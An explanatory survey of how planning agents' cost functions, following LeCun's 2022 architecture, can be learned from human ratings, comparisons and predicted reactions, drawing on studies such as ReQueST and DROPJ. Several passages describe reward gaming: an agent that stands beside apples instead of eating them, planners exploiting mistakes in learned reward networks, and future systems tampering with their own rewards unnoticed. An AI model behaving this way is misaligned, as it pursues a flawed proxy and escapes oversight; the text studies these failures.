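# Learning a planning agent's cost function from human data

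## What does a planning agent's cost function do, and why learn it from people?

A planning agent is a computer program, often the controller of a robot, that predicts the results of different courses of action and takes the one whose predicted results score best. The score comes from the agent's cost function, a rule that gives every situation a number, lower for better situations. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, more often use the term reward, which is cost with its sign reversed.

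Engineers write many cost functions by hand. A thermostat's cost, for example, can be the gap between the room's temperature and the setting on the dial. Costs that concern people are harder to write, because nobody has a formula for whether a guest feels welcome or a patient is in distress. One alternative is to fit all or part of the cost function to data from people, which produces a learned cost. People disagree about whether an agent can safely plan with a learned cost. Part of that disagreement starts from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. The paper describes a complete agent whose behaviour comes from a planner and a cost function. LeCun claimed little originality for the parts and proposed a way of combining them.

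### Planning with a world model

An encoder turns raw readings from cameras and other sensors into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the situation in compressed form. The planner then proposes a sequence of actions. Starting from the latent state, the agent's world model predicts the state that the first action would produce, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the next state, and so on to the end of the sequence. The cost function scores every predicted state, and the planner adds up the scores. The planner then changes the sequence to try to lower the total, and repeats the process until it finds no further improvement. The agent carries out only the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence before it observes the world and plans again.

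The agent discards most of each plan because its world model's errors accumulate, since each prediction builds on the last. A new observation lets it plan again from what has actually happened. Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and they have used predictive models since the 1950s. LeCun departs from classical practice by having the agent learn its world model, and part of its cost, from data.

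In symbols, let s₀ be the present latent state and a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ the actions of a candidate plan. The world model computes s₁ from s₀ and a₀, then s₂ from s₁ and a₁, and so on up to sₙ. The total cost of the plan is

J = c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(sₙ) + V(sₙ)

where c is the cost of a single state and V comes from the critic, a trained model that estimates the cost still to come after the last predicted step. The number of steps, n, is the planning horizon. Without V, nothing beyond the horizon would count, and a plan that ended one step short of disaster would look as good as any other.

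LeCun's own formula adds the critic's estimate at every step instead of once at the end, so a cost that the critic predicts at step 1 can be counted twice if it occurs within the horizon. Control and reinforcement learning commonly use a single critic term at the end, which counts each future cost once.

Take a robot that helps in the home of an elderly resident. It is late afternoon, and the planner has narrowed the options down to plan A, helping the resident cook, and plan B, tidying up alone. With invented numbers and a horizon of three steps, the sums might look like this:

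| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Critic's estimate of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: help the resident cook | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| B: tidy up alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Plan A has the lower total, so the robot goes to help with the cooking. Over the three steps alone, plan B has the lower cost (1.6 against 2.2), since tidying keeps the robot away from hot pans and from a person it might bump into. The critic's estimate reverses the order because plan B ends with the floor clear but the resident unfed, and in the critic's training data such states came before high costs later in the evening. Suppose the resident now waves the robot out of the kitchen when it has carried out only the first action of plan A, perhaps fetching a chopping board. The next round of planning starts from a state in which she wants to be alone, so plan B may well have the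 lower total this time.

The robot's choice depends only on how the plans' totals compare. It would do the same thing if every total doubled or rose by five points. It would still cook if the cost function overstated plan A by 0.3, but an overstatement of 1.2 would make it tidy instead.

A planner usually cannot compare every possible plan. Ten possible actions at each of five steps already give 100,000 sequences, and a robot arm's movements vary continuously. LeCun prefers to make every module differentiable, so that the planner can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each action would raise or lower the total cost. The planner then adjusts the whole sequence to reduce that cost. When the actions are discrete, or the cost jumps abruptly from one action to the next, he uses older search methods such as dynamic programming and tree search instead.

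### LeCun's 2022 architecture

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a plain-language preview of the paper, divides the agent into six modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a latent state. The world model predicts what follows from an action. The actor plans by proposing action sequences and improving them. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. The cost module outputs a single number that LeCun calls the energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". Its two parts are a fixed intrinsic cost, which measures how bad a state is in itself, and a critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states.

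The world model learns through self-supervised prediction, in which it predicts one part of its data from another, such as the next stretch of a video from the previous one, without human labels. LeCun has it predict latent states instead of pixels so that it can ignore details nobody could forecast, such as the position of each leaf on a roadside tree. This training doesn't mark outcomes as good or bad, so a world model may accurately predict that a pan will boil over or that a resident will burst into tears without containing any preference about either. The preferences are all in the cost module, so two robots with the same world model but different costs could behave very differently.

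The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost, so it adds no preferences of its own. During planning, the memory records a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state, looks up the intrinsic cost at some later time, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and that later cost. This is the simplest scheme LeCun gives, and he also mentions richer ones that predict discounted sums of future costs. Some of the stored states are real and others were only predicted in an earlier round of planning, but the target comes from the intrinsic cost in both cases. If the intrinsic cost of a later state is wrong, a perfectly trained critic will therefore reproduce that error when it predicts the cost from an earlier state.

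Planning is also slow, so LeCun gives the agent a second way to act. The agent trains a policy, a network that maps a state directly to an action, to reproduce the planner's choices. A robot that had planned its way around the same kitchen many times could then move around it without planning, using neither the world model nor the cost function. But the policy learned from choices based on the cost function, so a fault in the cost function would carry over into the policy's behaviour.

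### What goes into the intrinsic cost

LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the brain's amygdala, which he associates with basic drives. His first candidate terms concern the robot's own body. "Pain" would be excessive external force, "hunger" would be a low energy reserve, and "instinctive fears" would be of dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity. Other terms would push the agent to learn. A legged robot might find it pleasant to stand up, and a curiosity term would favour new situations, which would also give the world model more varied data. A third group of terms concerns people. The agent might find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Its cost might also be low when it perceives joy in people nearby, which LeCun likens to empathy.

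The module combines these terms as a weighted sum,

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

with one function ICᵢ for each drive and a weight uᵢ that sets how much the drive counts. The critic has the same form, with its own trainable functions and weights.

He wants the intrinsic cost fixed "to prevent a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He explains little beyond that, but the reasoning can be reconstructed. Everything in the agent works to lower the cost module's output. If training could also change the module, the easiest way to do this would be to make the output low for everything, and then no plan would be better than any other. Drift would be slower, with states that once had a high cost gradually coming to have a low one. Fixing the intrinsic cost prevents both problems and also makes the critic's training steadier, because its target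 doesn't change.

This protection is incomplete, though, because the configurator sets the weights on the immutable functions so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. Even if nobody could edit a term for human pain, it would have no effect on any plan while its weight was zero. LeCun recognizes some of this danger. He warns that elaborate modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, and he suggests adjusting only the weights in that module. But he also describes the configurator as the least understood part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals, so the protection depends partly on a module that he has not yet specified.

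### The programme in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to build systems of this kind at a start-up, AMI Labs (short for advanced machine intelligence), where he is executive chairman. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, covered his explanation of the move at a conference in July. In the company's statement of aims, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, the founders promise systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". They expect these systems to matter most in industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. The company has not yet released a product. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Saudi newspaper Okaz in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* ("Billions chase 'spatial intelligence'"), co-founder Michael Rabbat described it as still researching and building, and it has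 disclosed neither product plans nor a timetable.

The planning loop has hardly changed since 2022. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, LeCun (2026) still has an agent search for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, and he still advises colleagues to prefer model-predictive control to reinforcement learning. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not turn out as predicted, to correct the world model or the critic. But the costs in his diagrams look different from the drives of 2022. A task cost measures whether the final predicted state achieves the goal, and guardrail costs, which apply along the way, are meant to keep every plan within safe limits.

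His examples of task costs are mostly distances. For a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, the upper level of the planner minimises the distance to Paris, which makes getting to the airport the subgoal for the level below. DINO-WM, a 2024 robot-planning system that he presents among the results, also minimises a distance. It encodes pictures of the present scene and the desired one, and searches for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to that of the desired scene.

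This kind of distance needs no model of human preferences, because the person who supplies the target picture has already decided what would be good. It suits a robot that has to push a block into a corner, but not the home-care robot, because no single picture shows that a resident is doing well. A target photograph of her smiling at the stove would also match the end of an afternoon in which she was miserable until the last minute. The planning results therefore support the design's world model much more than they support the social half of the 2022 cost module.

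In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". An agent that does whatever minimises its cost is controllable in the sense that whoever sets the cost sets the behaviour. But it is safe only if the cost is right, and where people's welfare is at stake, someone has to explain where the right cost would come from.

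### Why some terms need human data

The rules of a game supply a cost function, but a household has no such rules. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, discusses programs for chess and Go in which one component proposes moves and another evaluates them. The evaluating network can learn from finished games because the rules determine who won, and the program can use that result to score the earlier moves.

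Some of LeCun's intrinsic costs are nearly as easy as a game. A hunger term can read the battery's charge and rise as it falls, and a pain term can compare a force sensor with a threshold. An engineer can write either in a few lines and check them by eye. (The world model has to predict the battery level and the force for future states, but it can learn that from the robot's own sensor records.)

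"People nearby are happy" differs from the other items on the list because no sensor measures it. The cost function receives a latent state, perhaps several thousand numbers that self-supervised training has arranged for prediction, and no engineer assigned any of them to mean happiness. The engineer could instead write a rule about the camera image that lowers the cost for every smile in view. The rule would go wrong on a polite smile, on a resident whose face a stroke has partly paralysed, and on the photographs of grandchildren on the refrigerator door. She could add a clause for each of these, but she would soon need more. She would also have to decide what she means by "happy". A resident may be cross for ten minutes because the robot reminded her to take her tablets, and the engineer would have to choose whether the rule counts those ten minutes as bad.

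When programmers meet a category that people recognise easily but cannot define, they usually collect examples, ask people to label them, and train a network to reproduce the labels. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, points out that LeCun gives no code or pseudocode for the social terms. He guesses that LeCun may have a similar method in mind, in which people rate frames of video from the robot's camera, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes invites correction and does not endorse the method, because he expects a planner to find and exploit the network's mistakes.

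If the guess is roughly right, the module is trained beforehand, and "immutable" means only that it doesn't change once the agent is running. LeCun's two worries, collapse and drift, both concern a cost that keeps changing while the agent pursues it, so a frozen network addresses them about as well as a hand-written formula would. The network is less transparent, though, because nobody can read several million weights and see whether they are sensible, as anyone can with a battery threshold.

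A world model that predicts people well probably represents something like their moods, since a person's mood helps to predict what she will do next. Perhaps the cost function could use that part of the latent state, instead of learning to recognise moods from labels alone. Somebody would still have to find that part, and the obvious way is to run the model on situations where people have already judged the mood and see which numbers vary with the judgements. This also requires labels, though possibly far fewer than training a network from scratch.

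LeCun leaves room for costs that come from people, in a trainable module called the critic. He lists four ways to specify how an agent behaves: program the behaviour directly, write an objective and let the agent plan for it, train a policy to copy an expert, or infer the objective that an expert's actions appear to serve. He favours writing an objective over programming behaviour because he thinks it takes less engineering and survives changes in the environment better. An objective inferred from experts would go into the critic. He puts the drives that concern human joy and pain in the intrinsic cost, which can't change afterwards, and he describes no procedure for specifying them.

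The data for such terms can come from three sources. People can score situations, such as short clips of the robot and the resident in the kitchen, and a network can learn to predict the scores they would give. A model can learn to predict how people react, so that a plan gets a high cost when the model predicts that the resident will send the robot away. Or an algorithm can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a cost from people's behaviour. For example, it can take a record of how experienced human carers divide an afternoon between cooking and tidying, and find a cost under which those choices make sense.

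## How is a cost function trained on human ratings?

Ratings are the most direct of these three sources because people state how good a situation is and the network only has to reproduce their answers. Byrnes guesses that LeCun's social terms would be trained this way, and he calls the resulting network the Prosociality Score Model.

### From five questions to one score

The robot first records video with sound. Its behaviour hardly matters at this stage, and Byrnes suggests that it might flail at random. Paid raters then look at frames from the robot's point of view and answer five questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Am I interacting with humans? Are nearby humans experiencing joy? Am I in the company of humans? Is a human praising me? Is a human in pain? The network learns to predict a weighted average of the five answers from the frame, with a negative weight on pain. Engineers then freeze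 and install the network, and its score counts towards the intrinsic cost with the sign reversed.

Suppose raters see two frames from the home-care robot's camera. In one, the robot is helping the resident cook. In the other, it is guiding her through painful hip exercises, and she is thanking it. The ratings are invented.

| Question | Cooking | Hip exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with humans | 8 | 10 |
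| Joy nearby | 6 | 5 |
| Company of humans | 9 | 10 |
| Praise | 3 | 6 |
| Pain | 2 | 6 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **4.8** | **5.0** |
| **Score with pain counted double** | **3.7** | **3.2** |

With equal weights, the cooking frame scores (8 + 6 + 9 + 3 − 2) / 5 = 4.8, slightly less than the exercises. If pain counts double (and the divisor becomes six), cooking scores higher. Byrnes doesn't specify the weights, so whoever builds the module has to choose them. The ratings can't determine them, because nobody asked the raters how much praise makes up for a point of pain. The questions also overlap. A robot that never leaves the resident's side gets credit for both interaction and company, so equal weights on the questions don't give equal weight to the things that matter to her.

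Byrnes has the network learn the weighted average of the five answers, so engineers would have to retrain it whenever they changed a weight. They could instead train it to predict each answer separately and combine the predictions afterwards. That would also let them see whether a bad score came from failing to detect pain or from detecting praise that wasn't there.

### Fitting scores and fitting comparisons

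To train the network, engineers adjust it until a measure of its errors, called the loss, is as small as they can make it. When the data are scores, the usual method is regression. If f(x) is the network's output for frame x, and y is the raters' score, the loss for that frame can be

(f(x) − y)²

An output of 5.5 for the cooking frame gives a loss of 0.7², or 0.49. When raters disagree, the form of the loss affects how much each rating counts. If three people score a frame 4, 5 and 9, the squared error is smallest at their mean, 6. The absolute error, |f(x) − y|, is smallest at their median, 5, and raising the third score would not change that.

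Scores are hard to compare between people, because one person's 6 may be another's 8. Many researchers therefore show a rater two clips, A and B, and ask only which is better. The network still gives each clip a score, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f(A) − f(B))))

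If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater prefers either one is 50%. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring clip, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the rater's choice. If A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when she picks B, so the less expected choice changes the network more. For clips that last several steps, f(A) is usually the sum of the steps' scores. Comparisons of whole clips can then train the network to score single moments, which a planner needs to add up the cost of a plan.

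Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, which is enough for a planner that compares plans of equal length. But the size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. Suppose 99 raters in 100 prefer a clean worktop to a slightly dusty one, but only 60 in 100 think the robot should wake a dozing resident for her tablets. From these answers alone, the model would score the worktops 4.6 points apart and the clips of waking her and letting her sleep only 0.4 apart, although a missed dose may matter far more than dust. The learned term is also added to hunger and the other drives, and comparisons between clips don't determine how much weight it should have in that sum.

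### How well networks predict people's ratings of video

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) tried both kinds of training on short video clips. Raters reported how a clip made them feel, not how the people in it felt, so they may have been amused by a fall that hurt someone. The task is still close to the one Byrnes describes, since a network has to predict a human reaction from video.

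The first dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy, contains 61,046 clips averaging 14 seconds. The researchers removed the sound so that music could not reveal the mood. About 13 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk watched each clip, picked the emotions it evoked most strongly from a list of 27, and rated their intensity from 1 to 10. Because people reacted differently, the networks learned by regression to predict the whole spread of answers. A prediction counted as correct if the network's top emotion was among the viewers' top three. On clips it had not seen in training, the best network was right 68.9% of the time. Random guessing would score 11.1%, but a fairer comparison is a program that always answered "amusement", which scored 35.7%.

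For the second dataset, Video to Valence, workers compared the pleasantness of clips drawn from the first. The researchers collected up to nine judgements on each pair and kept the pair only if at least eight workers agreed. A network trained with the comparison loss put 86.7% of the test pairs in the right order, where chance is 50%. It ordered whole lists of three or four clips correctly 44.6% of the time, against 17% by chance. The best results required a network that had already learned to recognise human actions. Without that preparation, the same design managed only 63.4% on pairs. (Pretraining by self-supervised prediction may offer a similar head start without labels.)

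These results are from 2022, and newer video models may well do better. The 86.7% figure also covers only easy cases, because the researchers had thrown out the pairs on which people disagreed. Even on the remaining pairs, the network contradicted a nearly unanimous panel about one time in eight. Mazeika and colleagues discourage using their data in deployed systems, partly because their raters may not represent the range of human cultures.

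One of their checks bears directly on Byrnes's question about joy. They tried to predict which of two clips people found more pleasant. Using only the amount of joy that viewers had reported, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Using all 27 reported emotions, they were right 89.6% of the time. The first result is partly due to their choice of pairs. They deliberately included clips with similar emotional responses, because comparing a joyful clip with a frightening one would have taught the network little. But a planner will often face similarly close choices. A measure of joy might distinguish a good afternoon from a terrible one but help little in choosing between two fairly good ones.

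### Judging behaviour before it happens

By then, researchers had been training agents on learned scores for several years. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare clips, a second or two long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. A neural network learned from the comparisons how to score the agent's behaviour, and the agent practised to raise its score while people kept comparing new clips. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, proposed the method as a general research programme, in which the agent learns what the user wants separately from how to achieve it.

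In the 2017 experiments, people judged things the agent had already done. That is harmless in a video game, but a kitchen robot would have to scald somebody before a rater could mark scalding as bad. An agent with a world model can instead produce clips of behaviour that has never taken place for people to judge. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for this called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation.

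ReQueST starts with a world model trained on recorded behaviour. It then searches for an imagined sequence of states and actions, τ, that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a label for the sequence would be and p is its probability under the world model. A large λ keeps the clips realistic, and a small one allows strange clips that might reveal more. The algorithm uses four versions of J in turn:

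- **Uncertainty:** sequences on which several separately trained reward networks disagree.
- **High predicted reward:** sequences that the networks rate highly, perhaps by mistake.
- **Low predicted reward:** sequences that look dangerous to the networks, since ordinary behaviour contains few examples of danger.
- **Novelty:** sequences unlike any that already have labels.

The user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, the networks train on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent starts planning in the real environment only after that. Each label stands for a fixed reward. In one of the tasks, the rewards were +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so even a small chance of danger could outweigh a likely success. For example, a step that the networks gave a 60% chance of being good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe would have an expected reward of 0.6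 − 1.0 = −0.4.

In that task, the agent had to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. Training began with a few demonstrations of the agent moving up and to the right to the goal. The networks learned from these to predict even higher reward for going further in the same direction, so the first high-reward clips showed the agent in the far corner, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent could act on it. After training, the networks correctly identified every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose labels came only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

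Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour imagined behaviour. The agent trained in the corner far from the trap and started the test in the corner near it, so the competing methods had little chance to learn about the trap. When the researchers tested the agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. The "user" was also simulated by a program that looked up the correct label. Real people might have struggled in the third task, a car-racing game, where the search produced incomprehensible clips until the researchers forced it to follow the world model closely.

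*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used ratings from people instead of a program. The agent saw a simulated arena in the first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to collect data for the world model, and rating took another 10 person-hours. To rate a clip generated by the world model, a contractor watched it and used the mouse to draw a curve between −1 and 1 showing how well things were going at each moment. A network learned to predict the height of the curve by regression. The contractors drew 700 curves, 500 for clips of random behaviour and 200 for clips that the current network scored especially high or low.

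The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times during training, even in its best case. Across the arena sizes, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all of its falls during training were slips by contractors collecting data. When the contractors gave simple labels instead of curves, the agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the network had few good examples to learn from, whereas the curves also included credit for getting closer to an apple.

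The curves also caused a problem. The contractors scored nearness to an apple, as instructed, but the goal was for the agent to eat the apples. The best plan under the learned reward was therefore to walk up to an apple and stand there. To get the apples eaten, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written rule that gave a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and then dropped sharply, as it does when a nearby apple disappears.

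The method also assumes that people can recognise danger in the clips they rate. Rahtz and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for current tasks but doubt that it will hold for future systems, which might interfere with their own rewards in ways that nobody watching a clip would notice.

### Comparisons with reasons

ReQueST is slow for the person labelling clips, who has to wait while a computer searches for each new batch. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) measured more than three minutes of computing per 50-step clip. For their best ReQueST agent, the waiting came to about four hours. In their own method, DROPJ, a person makes the clips instead, by playing the game inside the world model.

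One test used a car racing task, where the car should cover as much new road as possible and keep off the grass. The world model learned from 600 recorded episodes. A person then drove for ten short episodes in the simulated version, about five minutes in all, and sometimes left the road on purpose to provide examples of danger. The computer cut this driving into clips of 20 steps and showed them in pairs. For each pair, the rater said whether each clip was safe, and chose a favourite only if both were. Rating the 500 pairs took about 66 minutes.

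The answers go into the Bradley-Terry loss as a target probability. If only the first clip is safe, the target is 100% for that clip. If both are safe and the rater prefers the first, perhaps because the car gets further, the target is 75%. The difference between the two scores settles at 1.1 when the target is 75%, but no finite difference can reach a target of 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart. This shows that safety answers affect the network more strongly during training. Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a proof that the learned reward puts safety first, but a network trained this way can still misjudge an unfamiliar bend.

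The evaluation compared DROPJ with four other approaches: ReQueST, the same human-made clips with simple labels, comparisons without reasons, and a standard reinforcement learning agent that had access to the true reward. Each trained agent drove ten test episodes. For the same rating time, comparisons produced much better driving than labels, but only the safety answers made the car stay on the road more reliably. The DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on comparisons alone, and it slowed down for bends. It also covered less road than the best of those cars, a trade-off that might be acceptable in a city centre but not on a racetrack.

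The standard agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The methods that used a world model spent none, but this count excludes the recordings used to train the world model, in which a human driver sometimes made deliberate mistakes. For a home-care robot, some of these recordings would need to show accidents or near misses.

A second person judged the same clips, and a car trained on that person's answers stayed off the grass entirely. Among the pairs both people had answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those that contained an unsafe clip and on 23% of the rest. Performance fell only a little when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but the method broke down once more than about 15% of the safety answers were wrong. Two people would probably agree less often on whether a resident is distressed than on whether a car is on the grass,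 and the method tolerates few errors in answers of this kind.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, each with its own target probability, so that the rater could say which danger had determined the choice. Lowering the target for potholes from 100% to 95% produced a car that almost never left the road but hit potholes more often. When the researchers gave less importance to collisions, the car hit more potholes too, because the collisions knocked it into them.

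### Pixels or latent states?

A reward network can take as input either an image or the latent state that the agent computes from it. Rahtz and colleagues used images, so their world model had to generate every predicted frame before the reward network could score it. In DROPJ, the reward network scores latent states directly, and a decoder turns them into images only for the rater. LeCun's cost module would also take latent states as input.

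Latent states may also help the network generalise. If the resident repaints her kitchen, nearly every pixel changes, but a good latent state would still represent a person at the stove who looks tired, so the network could apply what it learned before the repainting. The evidence from car racing is mixed. The DROPJ car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but it did much worse when they changed both. The researchers suspect that the reward network relied on grey to identify road and green to identify grass, which would mean it still depended on surface appearance despite using latent states.

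Raters can't read latent states, so they judge a picture instead. The computer then attaches their answer to the corresponding latent state, which may contain more or less information than the picture shows. In the DROPJ study, both raters skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the world model had generated images that made no sense.

When a commenter on his essay raised the use of latent states, Byrnes replied that it might make the network's errors in new situations less severe, though he saw no reason for them to disappear. He added that it could make labelling much harder, because the latent state also reflects how the agent is thinking about what it sees. His example is a person who feels physically well but is in mental distress. The label should be "good" when the agent is thinking about her body and "bad" when it is thinking about her mind, but the rater sees the same picture both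 times.

For example, suppose the home-care robot overhears the resident take a worrying phone call at noon, and its latent state still carries that information at six, when she is smiling at the television. A rater who sees only the evening clip gives it 8 out of 10 for joy. The network then learns that a latent state containing her worry should get a high score. Showing the rater the whole day would help in this case, but only because someone already knew which earlier event mattered.

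Another suggestion in the same discussion was to train additional networks to translate latent states into text, so that people could read what the agent has inferred and judge that instead. Someone would have to keep checking the translations as long as the world model kept learning and its latent states changed.

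## Can a model that predicts people supply the cost?

Rating clips takes people many hours, but an enormous amount of video of people reacting to things already exists. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Peter McCluskey asked why LeCun would rely only on labelled examples when he could start from a model that predicts such video.

### Reading feelings out of a predictor

McCluskey proposed using self-supervised learning to predict what a typical human would feel. He imagined a transformer trained to predict both text and the next frame of a video, using data that included all available video of realistic body language. Engineers would then ask it to rate how good or bad a person would feel in a given situation. He thought this made LeCun's plan look less foolish than Byrnes had suggested, but he didn't think it would make the agent safe.

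Byrnes replied that nobody can ask a next-frame predictor how a person feels, because it takes in frames and only predicts which frames might come next. He wondered whether ChatGPT had misled McCluskey. Chatbots answer questions because their developers train them further, partly on human ratings, after the self-supervised stage. The text half of McCluskey's model would help a little, since engineers could give it a clip followed by the words "She feels" and have it complete the sentence. But the completion would be a prediction of what somebody would write about the clip, and people often write that someone is fine when she isn't.

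Another commenter supplied the missing step, a small classifier that predicts people's feelings from the model's embeddings. These embeddings are the latent states that a next-frame predictor computes in its inner layers, and they probably reflect people's moods. Engineers can train the classifier on a modest number of clips after people label the feelings in them. Byrnes replied that he had already made this point, because people who train networks on labels normally start from a self-supervised model.

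In its simplest form, the classifier is a weighted sum,

f(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

where z is the embedding, d is its length, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. If the embedding has 1,000 numbers, training has to fit 1,001 values, against millions for a network that starts from pixels. The loss can be any of those used for ratings, and the cost is −f(z).

A good predictor should greatly reduce the number of labels that people have to provide. Byrnes didn't dispute that, but said the hard, unsolved problems lay elsewhere. One is deciding what the classifier should read out. When the resident is cooking, engineers might want to know how she feels now, how she will feel after dinner, how she would say she feels, or how a typical person would feel in her place. McCluskey's wording suggests the last of these, but a typical person may enjoy company at dinner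 more than this resident does. The embedding may contain information about all four, and the labels determine which one the classifier learns. If the labels come from people watching clips, the classifier learns to predict what a viewer would conclude, so it will classify a resident who hides her pain well as comfortable.

It is also unclear how well the classifier would generalise. With few labels, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. If most of the happy clips showed daylight, for example, the classifier might partly measure brightness, and the robot would have a reason to open the curtains. If the predictor keeps learning after engineers freeze the classifier, z₁ could also come to represent something else while w₁ stays the same. Byrnes asked how LeCun's immutable cost could work when the latent states keep changing, and nobody in the discussion had a complete answer.

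### Predicting a driver's pulse or smile

Researchers can avoid some of the trouble with raters by measuring a bodily reaction and training a network to predict it. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, did this with the pulse. Four people each drove a simulated car around a maze for about 20 minutes, with an optical sensor on one finger. When someone is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which makes the pulse waves in the finger smaller. McDuff and Kapoor scaled the size of these waves from 0 to 1 and trained a network to predict it from the car's camera image. The network could then estimate how calm the driver would have been in a new scene.

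On images from the last quarter of each drive, the typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. Random guesses had an error 0.21 higher on average, but this is a weak comparison because always guessing the driver's average would also beat random guessing. The network gave its lowest values to alarming scenes, such as a tight turn close to a wall. One driver's pulse waves began to shrink before the car hit anything, so a reward based on pulse waves can signal danger to an agent earlier than a penalty for crashing.

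A second car then learned to drive by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

where r is the reward for the task, such as the car's speed, r̃ is the predicted size of the pulse waves, and λ sets the balance. Suppose driving fast has r = 1 and r̃ = 0.6, while parking has r = 0 and r̃ = 0.9. With λ = 0.25, driving scores 0.70 and parking about 0.68, so the car drives. With λ = 0, parking wins by 0.9 to 0.6. McDuff and Kapoor saw much the same in the maze, where cars with a very low λ stayed safe by barely moving. Values around 0.25 worked best. These cars learned faster than cars that had only the task reward, and they went longer without a collision. They also beat cars whose extra reward was a hand-written function of the distance to the nearest wall, so the network had probably learned more than how close the walls were.

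The drivers were reacting to danger to themselves, so this reward is closer to LeCun's "instinctive fears" than to empathy. A home-care robot would need the resident's reactions, recorded alongside what the robot saw. Even then, her pulse would mostly indicate physiological arousal, which a visit from her grandson might raise as much as a fall would.

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, chose smiles as a more positive signal. Five drivers explored a simulated maze for an average of 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed their faces. Software estimated from the video the probability that the driver was smiling, and a network learned to predict this from the view of the road. The researchers also trained a second network to imitate a human driver by choosing among five steering angles. For each angle, they multiplied the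 predicted smile for that direction by 6 and added it to the imitation network's score. The car then took the angle with the highest total, which amounts to planning one step ahead.

They let each version of the car drive for 2,000 seconds and put it back at a random place after every crash. For comparison, they combined the same imitation network with the earlier pulse reward.

| Policy | Average time before a crash | Average area covered | Area per second | Crashes |
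|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 52.9 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 87.6 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 79.8 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

The car with predicted smiles covered more ground in total than the car that only imitated because it drove for longer before crashing, but it covered slightly less ground per second. Zadok and colleagues nevertheless interpret the larger area as evidence that positive feelings encourage exploration. The smile reward did produce a bolder car than the pulse reward. The researchers had chosen the multiplier by trying several values in the same kind of test, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

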